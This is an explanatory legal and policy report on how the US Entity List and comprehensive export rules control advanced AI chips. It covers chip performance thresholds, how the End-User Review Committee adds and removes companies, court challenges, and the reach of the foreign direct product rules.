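# The Entity List and Comprehensive Rules in US AI Chip Export Control

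## What is the Entity List, and where does it fit among US chip controls?

The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, institutions and people. Anyone who wants to send them certain American goods, software or technology needs a US government license, even if other buyers in the same country can receive the same items without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes the list, which began in 1997 as a measure against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It is now one of the two main tools with which the United States tries to keep advanced AI chips from the Chinese military and the firms that supply it. The other is the comprehensive rule, which restricts exports by type of chip, country or use and applies to every buyer that fits its terms, including those BIS has not identified. Comprehensive rules on AI chips date from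 October 2022, and BIS has revised them several times since.

### Jurisdiction and licenses

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civil and military uses). The State Department controls most weapons exports under separate rules. The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS's jurisdiction is limited to items that are "subject to the EAR." *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by BIS, defines the phrase to cover everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now, so an American-made server resold from Singapore to Malaysia is still subject to the EAR. Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value (ordinarily 25 percent), or if they fall under a foreign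 direct product rule because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Published software and the results of fundamental research are not covered.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a license. BIS warns exporters not to confuse the two, since a license is needed only when another part of the regulations requires it. Many everyday goods are designated EAR99, which means they are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. Exporters can send EAR99 goods to most places without a license.

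Where a license requirement applies, the seller must apply to BIS and wait for approval before exporting an item from the United States, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country. How restrictive the requirement is depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. BIS also writes license exceptions, which let sellers who meet their conditions ship without applying.

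### Product, destination, use and name

BIS can attach a license requirement to a product, a destination, a use or a named party, and the chip controls employ all four.

Whether an export needs a license nearly always depends on both the product and its destination. An advanced AI chip can go to Germany without a license but needs one for China. Since October 2023, the chip requirement has covered three sets of countries, including Country Group D:5, which is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also depends partly on ownership. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever it is located. A Chinese firm therefore needs a license for chips in its Malaysian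 data center, just as it would in Shanghai.

Use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The October 2022 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), introduced one for supercomputers in China. Some chips and computers that otherwise need no license require one if the seller knows they are bound for such a machine. BIS also told "U.S. persons" in the rule that they need a license for certain work that supports chip development or production in China, even if they ship nothing.

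The Entity List sets controls on named parties. In its introduction to the list, BIS describes these license requirements as independent of, and in addition to, all others. If a transaction triggers several requirements, the seller files one application. BIS reviews it under every applicable policy and denies it if any of them requires denial.

### How the rules define an AI chip

Product controls apply to AI chips whether or not the buyer is on any list. The Commerce Control List covers the chips under entry 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them under entry 4A090. A buyer therefore cannot avoid these controls by ordering the chips already installed in a server.

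To decide which chips count, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula stands in the text of 3A090 that BIS published in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is the calculation D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the teraFLOPS or TOPS figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, usually 8, 16 or 32 bits. If a chip contains several processing units, their values are added, and if it can calculate at several bit lengths,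 the highest result counts.

The TPP of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip released in 2022, can be calculated from its published speeds. NVIDIA gives the server-module version (the H100 SXM) a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but its datasheet notes that this figure assumes sparsity and that the speed is half as high without it (NVIDIA, 2024). Sparsity is a technique that uses the zeros in a neural network to skip work. When a chip can calculate with or without sparsity, BIS bases the TPP on the speed without it. The 16-bit speed is therefore 989.5 teraFLOPS, and multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit speed, which is 3,958 teraFLOPS with sparsity and 1,979 without, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 8. Multiplying by bit length largely removes the advantage a maker might get from quoting speed in one number format rather than another.

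The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Its predecessor, the A100, is only just over the threshold, with a TPP of 4,992 based on the 312 teraFLOPS that NVIDIA (2022) lists at 16 bits without sparsity.

A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest part of 3A090 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a performance density of about 19.4. Without a density test, a designer could stay under 4,800 TPP by making smaller chips, and customers could buy more of them. Another part of 3A090 covers chips somewhat below these levels. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is under 4,800, so 3A090 does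 not cover most gaming hardware.

BIS rewrote the 2022 thresholds in October 2023 after learning that chips outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled chips.

BIS has also relaxed its license review for some chips above the control threshold. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 as an example, and the H100's published specifications also fall under both limits. The seller must meet several conditions, including that shipments of the chip to China and Macau not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory test the goods before export.

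### The list itself

If chips already require a license for China, adding a Chinese company to the Entity List mainly restricts its access to other items. Many entries cover "all items subject to the EAR", so a seller needs a license even for an EAR99 item that an unlisted company in China could buy without one. License exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them. Each entry has separate columns for the license requirement and the review policy, so BIS can set both company by company. Some entries list only an address and apply to every entity that uses it.

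The January 2026 change made listings matter more for the chips as well. While BIS presumed denial for all of China, a listing made little difference to a Chinese buyer's chances of getting an H200. Sellers must now certify, among other things, that the controls on end users and end uses, which include the Entity List, do not prohibit the transaction.

A listing can matter much more for a company outside China. In January 2025 BIS adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. That May it announced it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and it planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of fiscal year 2026, according to *BIS Export Controls* (2026) by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Without that worldwide requirement, a trading company in Singapore with no Chinese parent can usually buy H100s without a license, but it needs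 one once BIS lists it.

An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee (ERC), decides which parties to add to the list. Most are listed because they are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The original purpose was much narrower. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, could already tell exporters, individually or by amending the regulations, that sales to a particular customer needed a license. In February 1997, *Entity List* (1997) created a standing public list for such notices, at first to warn exporters of customers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. Later amendments added activities subject to State Department sanctions as a ground for listing, and then the national security and foreign policy ground, which is broad enough to cover a chip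 designer or a cloud company.

By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions risk. It stayed near that size because BIS added no entities between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The analysis also reports that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to that point arose from Entity List violations. That share does not measure how much trade the list prevents.

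BIS has other tools that work by name, and news reports often run them together with the Entity List:

- The Military End-User List names parties that BIS has found to be military end users in China and a few other countries, and it requires a license for a specified set of items.
- The Unverified List names parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm in a check, which deprives sellers of license exceptions and obliges them to collect a signed statement from the customer before shipping goods that need no license.
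- A denial order forbids a named person or company, typically one that has broken the rules, to take part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR.
- An is-informed letter tells a particular company that certain of its exports now need a license, without a published rule.

The Entity List is most closely related to the is-informed letter, since both come from that older power to notify exporters. In practice, a letter binds the company that receives it, while a listing is public and so binds every seller in the world who handles items subject to the EAR.

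### When can names replace a rule?

Up to early 2025, BIS mostly used listings and comprehensive rules together. The October 2022 chip rule tightened restrictions on certain companies already on the Entity List. BIS listed 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips alongside its October 2023 update, and it published more listings with the December 2024 rule. On January 15, 2025, it issued a rule for chip factories and 16 new listings (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). In each case, the rule set general limits, and the listings covered particular companies that BIS thought were working around those limits or building their own chips.

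The harder question is when an agency that cannot get a general rule, or does not want one, can list companies instead and lose little. A common argument for listings is that they are less burdensome, which may be right if it means the burden on BIS: the staff time, evidence and agreement from other departments that it needs before it can act.

Listing companies may save BIS less work than it seems, compared with writing a comprehensive rule. The slowest part of ordinary American rulemaking is the advance notice and public comment, and the 2018 act exempts BIS from both. BIS put the January 2026 chip rule into force on the day it was published. So if a comprehensive rule takes more work than a listing, the extra work must come from drafting it and getting the rest of the government to agree. Repeated listings also take work. In the preamble to the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which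 extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties, BIS complained of the "substantial efforts" it had spent pursuing new affiliates one rule at a time. Even a single company can require several rules. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 over electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name.

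Exporters bear a separate burden. BIS estimates that a license application takes 29.7 minutes, but that covers only the form, not the lost sale, the delay, or the work of screening customers against a list of thousands of names. A supplier may lose a lot of money when its biggest customer is listed, even if the listing took BIS little effort. A rule that takes BIS a year to write may add no costs for most exporters.

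Diplomacy also affects when BIS adds companies to the list. The Affiliates Rule was meant to save BIS work, and by an estimate that Koren and Spicher cite, it brought about 20,000 companies in China under control at once. China retaliated. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, the Commerce Department suspended the rule, at first for a year and now until January 10, 2027, and paused all export control actions affecting China. The eight months without a new listing followed, although preparing one had become no harder for BIS.

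## How does a company get onto the list, and off it?

A company goes on the Entity List when the End-User Review Committee (ERC) votes to put it there. The procedure is in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an appendix to the EAR. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also has members from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Under the supplement, only member agencies may propose a company, which they do by sending its name to the chair. A member of Congress who wants a firm listed therefore has to persuade one of these agencies to propose it.

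The committee must vote on a proposal within 30 days after the chair circulates it, unless all the members agree to postpone. The supplement sets no deadline for circulating the proposal, which leaves Commerce some control over the timing.

The ERC can add a company by majority vote. If only the four permanent members vote, three must agree, and a two-two split sends the question to a higher body. An agency that loses the vote can also appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries sit, then to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads, and finally to the President. A single department can therefore delay a listing but cannot veto it in the ERC. Agencies disagreed for a long time over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips.

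The committee also sets the terms of the entry, including the license requirement and the policy for reviewing applications. It may instead decide to notify a party individually through an is-informed letter, which the chair prepares. A BIS staff directory named only three employees for the ERC, according to *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025), although investigators and specialists in the member agencies do much of the work behind each proposal.

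### The evidence

Under section 744.11 of the EAR, the committee can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to show that the company broke a law. Moloney points out that some of the grounds for listing do not even require a connection with goods subject to the EAR.

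The reasons BIS publishes for listing companies vary a lot in detail. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS listed 32 entities and accused two of them of acquiring American chipmaking equipment without a license for two named subsidiaries of the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC. BIS wrote only that four companies called NetForward posed a risk of circumventing export controls and diverting goods to listed parties. Moloney gives the older example of the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, which BIS listed in 2018 over a "significant risk" of activities that could harm national security. Moloney thinks the actual concern was probably the long-term viability of American chip manufacturing.

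The committee may have much better evidence than it publishes, but a listed company has trouble finding out. BIS listed the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC in December 2022. In September 2023 its law firm, Husch Blackwell, asked under the Freedom of Information Act for the proposal that had gone to the ERC. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). It later released 124 pages in part, then another 17 in full or in part. In October 2025 Judge John Bates ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding the rest, but he did not order their release. Almost three years after the listing, YMTC's lawyers were still seeking the withheld pages.

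### Publication

BIS turns the committee's decision into an amendment to the EAR and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The supplement doesn't provide for telling the company about the proposal or letting it respond. The 32 listings of 2025 took effect on September 12, four days before they were due to appear in print.

BIS makes an allowance for goods in transit through a savings clause. A shipment that was already aboard a carrier on its way to a port on September 12, under an actual order, could proceed on the old terms if it arrived by October 14. A server still in the seller's warehouse on September 12 did not qualify, even if the customer had paid for it.

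One rule can cover many unrelated cases. The September 2025 rule included two Chinese companies involved in making AI chips, Turkish traders supplying Russia, biotechnology firms that might supply Chinese military medicine, and an institute with connections to China's balloon program. Combining cases saves BIS drafting work, but the committee still needs evidence to make a finding about each company.

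### Why BIS can act without public comment

BIS does not have to give advance notice or take public comment because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts functions exercised under the export control statute from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The section also exempts those functions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to sue. The previous export control law contained the same exemption, according to ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure. BIS must still notify congressional committees before amending the regulations, under another part of section 4821.

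The exemption also covers comprehensive rules, so it gives listings no advantage over them. BIS often issues comprehensive rules as interim final rules, which take effect before it collects comments. The agency can then take a long time to consider the comments. More than thirteen months after publishing the Affiliates Rule this way, BIS stated in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that it had not considered the comments when deciding to extend the rule's suspension, and that it would do so in later rulemaking.

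Listings are, however, easier to clear within the government than other changes to the EAR. Under Supplement No. 5, a final ERC decision counts as clearance by all the member agencies, including any that voted against it, and BIS can publish the listing without further interagency review. Any other change to the EAR that the ERC proposes is only a recommendation and has to go through the regular process. A department can therefore object to the wording of an entire comprehensive rule, but it can oppose a listing only by voting against it and appealing.

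Listings can also avoid White House review. Under Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, agencies send "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, which normally has up to 90 days to examine them and gather other agencies' objections. Rules with the largest economic effects also need a cost-benefit analysis. The September 2025 listings were labeled "not significant", so BIS did not have to submit them for review or analyze their costs and benefits. The label also exempted them from a 2025 order that requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one.

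A listing can still significantly affect the companies concerned, but nobody has to calculate what the suppliers will lose. BIS also applied the "not significant" label to the extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension, which concerned thousands of companies. The suspension kept things as they were, however, and a rule that imposes new controls on a whole industry is much more likely to count as significant.

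### Asking to come off

A listed company has had an explicit right to request removal since BIS (2008) added one to the regulations, in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The company writes to the chair of the ERC, in English, and gives its reasons. The chair passes the request to the member agencies, which have the same 30 days to vote. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it, although it could not block a listing by itself.

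The company receives the decision by letter and cannot appeal it within Commerce. But a member agency can appeal by the same route as for additions, and the higher bodies do not need to be unanimous. A removal that one department blocks in the ERC could therefore still succeed if another department appeals.

Few companies seem to apply for removal. In a 2020 paperwork notice, *Procedure for Parties on the Entity List and Unverified List*, BIS expected about five requests a year for the two lists combined, at three hours each. It now estimates 15 hours per request. Neither figure can include much of the time lawyers would need to investigate a company's sales and draft its case, particularly when the published reason for the listing is a single sentence.

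Moloney found that Hefei Bitland, a Chinese electronics company, spent four years on the list before BIS removed it in October 2024, and that three other companies were removed after about three years. Moloney treats these cases as evidence that the ERC ignores its 30-day limit, but the dates do not quite establish this, because they run from listing to removal and a company may not have applied at once. The 30 days also exclude BIS's internal review of each request before it goes to the ERC.

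A company may stay on the list even after a vote to remove it. In 2020, BIS listed the textile group Esquel's spinning mill in Xinjiang. Esquel said in a statement published by Just Style that the ERC agreed unanimously in late July 2021 to remove the mill on certain conditions. A year later the mill was still on the list.

The ERC itself also reviews the list every year, according to BIS, and the supplement requires it to check whether the grounds for each listing still hold.

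The removals of November 2025 went much faster. On October 8 BIS listed Arrow (China) Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), along with six aliases of the Hong Kong company. According to Reuters' *Quiet Backpedaling Seen on Some US Export Controls* (2025), the reason was the sale of American components that turned up in drones used by Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis. Arrow Electronics, the American distributor that owns the Chinese company, had sales of $28 billion in 2024. On October 18 it announced that the government was reversing the decision.

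BIS formally removed the Chinese company and the six aliases in *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), effective November 10, 33 days after the listing. It left the Hong Kong company on the list, still under a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR. Its stated reasons for the removals were information it had received about how the aliases were related to the Chinese company, the companies' promises to improve their export compliance, and the ERC's own review. An Arrow spokesman told Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld that the Hong Kong company was not an Arrow affiliate. If that is right, BIS had listed six of Arrow's names as aliases of an unrelated company.

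Arrow probably won the removals because it was a large American company that could point to a simple factual problem. A Chinese chip designer that disputes its ties to the military has to make a much harder argument to four departments at once. The trade truce with China is a less likely explanation. BIS published the removals alongside the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, but Arrow had announced the reversal before Trump and Xi met in Busan.

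The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended, would add another kind of request. A foreign company covered only because listed parties own it could ask for an exception to its owner's entry, even if the owner remained on the list.

### What a court will review

A company that fails with the ERC can go to court, but it will have few grounds for a challenge. The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. Esquel sued after BIS listed the Xinjiang mill, accusing it of using forced labor by members of Muslim minority groups, which Esquel denied.

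Because the export control statute rules out review under the APA, Esquel had to argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. This required showing that BIS had plainly exceeded its authority and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, which is much harder than showing that the agency was wrong. Esquel argued that the statute directs Commerce to list threats connected with weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure, and mentions human rights only elsewhere. The court replied that a catch-all clause lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, unless some law prohibits it. Esquel's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it difficult to argue that the law forbade adding them to the Entity List.

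Esquel also argued that BIS had not produced the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The judges doubted that they could enforce a regulation in this kind of case, and in any event refused to weigh the facts or BIS's explanation. The ERC must therefore meet the evidence standard, but a listed company cannot get a court to check whether it did.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney sees a risk that courts will now define "national security" more narrowly than BIS does, but expects them to uphold BIS's listings. I would put the risk lower than Moloney does.

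The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's judicial review provisions, which do not apply to export controls. Even before that decision, the D.C. Circuit had declined to apply the ordinary standard of review in Esquel's case.

Chinese companies have done better against a different list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The APA applies to those listings, so companies can challenge the Pentagon's reasoning in court in ways that companies on the Entity List cannot. On August 7, 2026, a federal judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug services company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of its reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A week later, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI because the lower court had upheld the listing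 on reasoning that the Pentagon had not given.

A company on the Entity List might be able to use the constitutional due process argument that succeeded on August 18 in the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. Hesai qualified for this protection because the listing damaged its reputation and also took away its legal right to be considered for certain government contracts. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered, but the judges answered that they could not assume a response would have made no difference.

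The statute that shields BIS from review under the APA does not mention the Constitution. Esquel raised due process in its complaint but did not rely on it in the request that reached the appeals court, so the judges never ruled on it. The Hesai opinion also draws on a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices in liquor stores naming a woman to whom nobody could sell alcohol. An Entity List entry is fairly similar, because the government publishes a company's name and forbids sellers to supply it. James Tysse, who argued both the Esquel and Hesai appeals and represents companies on such lists, said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the Hesai ruling could have implications for similar government lists.

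BIS would have good replies. Section 1260H covers companies that operate in the United States, and Hesai has an American subsidiary. Many parties on the Entity List have no presence there, so they have a weaker claim to constitutional protection. The court also left room for the government to skip advance notice if it can show specifically why notice would do harm. The Pentagon failed to show this for Hesai, which already knew it was a target. BIS could point out that a company with a month's warning can use it to buy the chips that the listing is meant to keep from it.

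## What does a listing stop, and how far does it reach?

A listing restricts what a company can receive. The license requirement usually covers every item subject to the EAR, from a rack of servers to an office laptop. Americans can still buy the company's products or invest in it unless another law forbids that, and the company can still download published software.

### Parties, penalties and exceptions

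The license requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, intermediate consignee (a forwarder or warehouse that handles the goods on the way), ultimate consignee or end user. A sale therefore needs a license if a listed trading company is buying for an unlisted customer, or if an unlisted reseller is ordering for a listed company. BIS (2020) explained that from 2008 to 2019 it typically spelled out these roles only in the background section of each rule that added names. The binding text, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk of* (2024), now refers to them directly.

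That text also forbids BIS to list a "U.S. person", which includes companies organized under American law. A listed Chinese group's American subsidiary could therefore buy servers for use in Texas, but it would need a license to send them to its parent.

A seller can violate the license requirement without knowing that a listed company is involved. BIS enforces the Entity List on a strict liability basis, according to *US significantly expands export control restricted party lists to reach affiliates*, a guide to the Affiliates Rule by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. BIS considers the seller's knowledge when setting the penalty.

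A listing also covers goods sent through another country. In 2020 BIS listed a Chinese customer of Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. In 2021 and 2022 the company shipped ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to the customer without a license. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the statutory maximum.

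The requirement covers software and know-how as well as machines. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which makes software for designing chips. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred American design technology to listed parties that develop supercomputers for China's military.

Listed entities usually lose access to license exceptions, but a few keep one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Aerospace Information Research Institute, the balloon-program institute added in September 2025, it kept an exception for US government-supported use of American land remote sensing satellite data. BIS also said it would review license applications for that purpose case by case and presume denial for everything else. It allows listed Indian and Pakistani entities another exception, for items that keep passenger aircraft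 safe.

Most entries carry a presumption of denial, but BIS set a stricter "policy of denial" for three Turkish companies that it accused of diverting goods to Russia.

### How the rules cover chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of them. A chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS claims jurisdiction over many such chips through its foreign direct product rules (FDPRs), which make up section 734.9 of the EAR.

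Each FDPR has a production condition, about how a manufacturer made the item, and a buyer or destination condition. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) gives two main ways to meet the production condition. The manufacturer may have used specified technology or software to make the item directly, or it may have used a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the product of specified American technology or software.

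An American company might use controlled technology to build an etching machine and sell it to a Taiwanese chip factory. If the machine is essential to production, it counts as a major component of the plant, and every wafer it etches meets the production condition. Equipment for testing chips counts too. Few factories make advanced chips without American machines, so in practice the buyer or destination usually decides whether an FDPR applies.

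An item that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, just as an American item is. BIS has attached license requirements for Entity List companies to several FDPRs, and it marks the affected entries with a numbered footnote.

BIS introduced the license requirement behind footnote 1 in August 2020. The footnote applies to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and many of its affiliates. The production condition covers specified technology and software for electronics, computers and telecommunications, and the item can be anything, including an unfinished wafer. The rule applies if the seller has "knowledge" that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to make, a part or piece of equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot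 avoid the rule by not asking.

Between 2020 and 2024, the German engineering company Bosch sold Huawei and its listed affiliates about $72 million worth of foreign-made motion and pressure sensors (the kind used in phones and cars) and automotive software without a license. These goods would never have passed through US customs. Bosch disclosed the sales itself and in June 2026 agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, about half their value.

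BIS gave footnote 1 some softer terms. Sellers can still use all the usual license exceptions for the foreign-made items if they meet the conditions. BIS also reviews license applications case by case if the items support only telecommunications below the 5G level.

Footnote 4 dates from the October 2022 chip rule, and BIS uses it mainly against companies involved in supercomputing and AI chips. Its buyer condition is essentially the same as footnote 1's. Its production condition is slightly broader because it also includes specified encryption technology and software, as the table of all the FDPRs in BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows. The license exceptions available under footnote 1 are not available under footnote 4.

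In September 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, five related companies and the chip firm Sino IC Technology, all with a license requirement for every item subject to the EAR and a presumption of denial. It added footnote 4 only for Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC, which it said were involved in producing high-performance chips, including AI chips. It also said that Shanghai Fudan had supplied technology to Russian military users.

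If Shanghai Fudan designed a fairly simple chip and ordered it from a factory in Taiwan, then under an ordinary listing the factory could probably deliver the chip without a license, because a chip made in Taiwan from a Chinese design is often not subject to the EAR. Under footnote 4, because the factory has American machines and knows that a footnote 4 company placed the order, it needs a license that BIS presumes it will refuse. For a company that designs chips and relies on others to make them, this can matter more than losing access to American goods.

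The five related companies have ordinary listings. One of them, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics (HK), has entries under China, Singapore and Taiwan. Footnote 4 would not apply if it ordered the simple chip for its own use, but would apply if it ordered the chip for Shanghai Fudan, because Shanghai Fudan would be the end user.

Footnote 5 concerns chipmaking equipment. BIS created it in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, for listed Chinese factories that it believes are making advanced chips or soon will be. The rule applies only to certain kinds of foreign-made equipment. Its production condition covers specified technology for chipmaking equipment, but equipment can also meet the condition if it contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant that uses the specified American technology. BIS tells sellers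 to presume that chipmaking equipment contains such a chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* therefore concludes that the new rules affect virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world.

BIS has jurisdiction over more of this equipment than it requires licenses for. For nearly all of it, companies headquartered in a group of allied countries don't need a footnote 5 license. The group includes Japan and the Netherlands, where the largest foreign toolmakers are based. A toolmaker headquartered in Singapore that ships from there needs one.

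The advanced computing FDPR, in section 734.9(h), does not depend on the Entity List. Its production condition covers much the same technology as footnote 4, but the rule applies only to chips above the thresholds in 3A090, computers that contain them, and some related products and technology. In late 2024 it covered items bound for China and certain other countries, or for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself was located. BIS has since extended the rule worldwide and kept that scope in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

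An H100 that travels from Taiwan to Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, although it usually needs no license. If BIS listed the German buyer, the seller would need a license, whether or not the listing carried footnote 4. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman took this position on Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that BIS listed without footnote 4.

### What a listing adds for a buyer in China

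The following table applies to a civilian company in China that is not building a supercomputer or making advanced chips. A buyer that does either, or that supplies the military, may need a license for the goods in the lower three rows even if it is not on the Entity List.

| Goods | Unlisted buyer | Listed buyer, no footnote 4 | Listed buyer with footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 | **License needed** because of the chip's performance and the destination. BIS reviews some chips case by case. | **License needed** for the same reasons and because of the listing. BIS usually presumes denial. | **License needed.** Footnote 4 adds little, because the advanced computing FDPR already covers chips made abroad. |
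| Weaker AI chip, below all the 3A090 thresholds | **Usually no license**, because the chip's performance does not trigger the strict controls. | **Depends on origin.** License needed if the chip is American or comes from the United States. Often not needed if it is made in Taiwan and shipped from there. | **License needed** in both cases, if the factory in Taiwan used the specified American technology or equipment. |
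| Ordinary server processor | **Usually no license**, because it is a common commercial item. | **Depends on origin.** License needed for a processor from an American factory, even if a distributor in Hong Kong has it in stock. Often not needed for one made in Taiwan. | **License needed** for both processors, on the same condition. |
| Networking gear | **Usually no license.** Some equipment with strong encryption goes under a license exception. | **Depends on origin.** License needed for American gear, and the exception no longer applies. Often not needed for foreign gear. | **License needed** for most foreign gear too, and for foreign-made chips that the supplier knows will go into gear the company has ordered. |

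BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that servers and networking equipment containing an advanced AI chip belong in the top row.

In the top row, a Chinese buyer needs a license in every column, so the listing affects only its chances of getting one. The listing has made a real difference to those chances only since January 2026, when BIS began to review H200 sales to unlisted companies case by case. A listing will therefore reduce a Chinese company's access to AI chips more when BIS is willing to approve sales to its competitors.

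The other rows show a bigger change. A company needs many ordinary processors and network switches to turn AI chips into a working data center, and it can buy them freely if it is unlisted. Once BIS lists the company, American suppliers need licenses to sell it these goods, their spare parts and their software updates, even if its AI chips are Chinese. Unlike the product controls on Nvidia chips, a listing can therefore make it harder to build a data center around Huawei chips.

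A listing is more restrictive if it carries footnote 4. According to Tom's Hardware, a listed company without footnote 4 may still be able to get some weaker AI chips, networking chips and other data center hardware from foreign factories. If it can switch from an American processor to one made in Taiwan, it may lose only some time and money. A company with footnote 4 has to find a manufacturer that does not depend on the specified American technology, or one willing to break the rule.

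The networking row also shows that footnote 4 covers more than direct sales. When a footnote 4 company orders a switch from a manufacturer in Vietnam, a Taiwanese firm that sells the manufacturer a chip for that switch needs a license if it knows who ordered the switch. The Taiwanese firm will often not know, because component makers sell in bulk and the manufacturer has no obvious reason to tell them.

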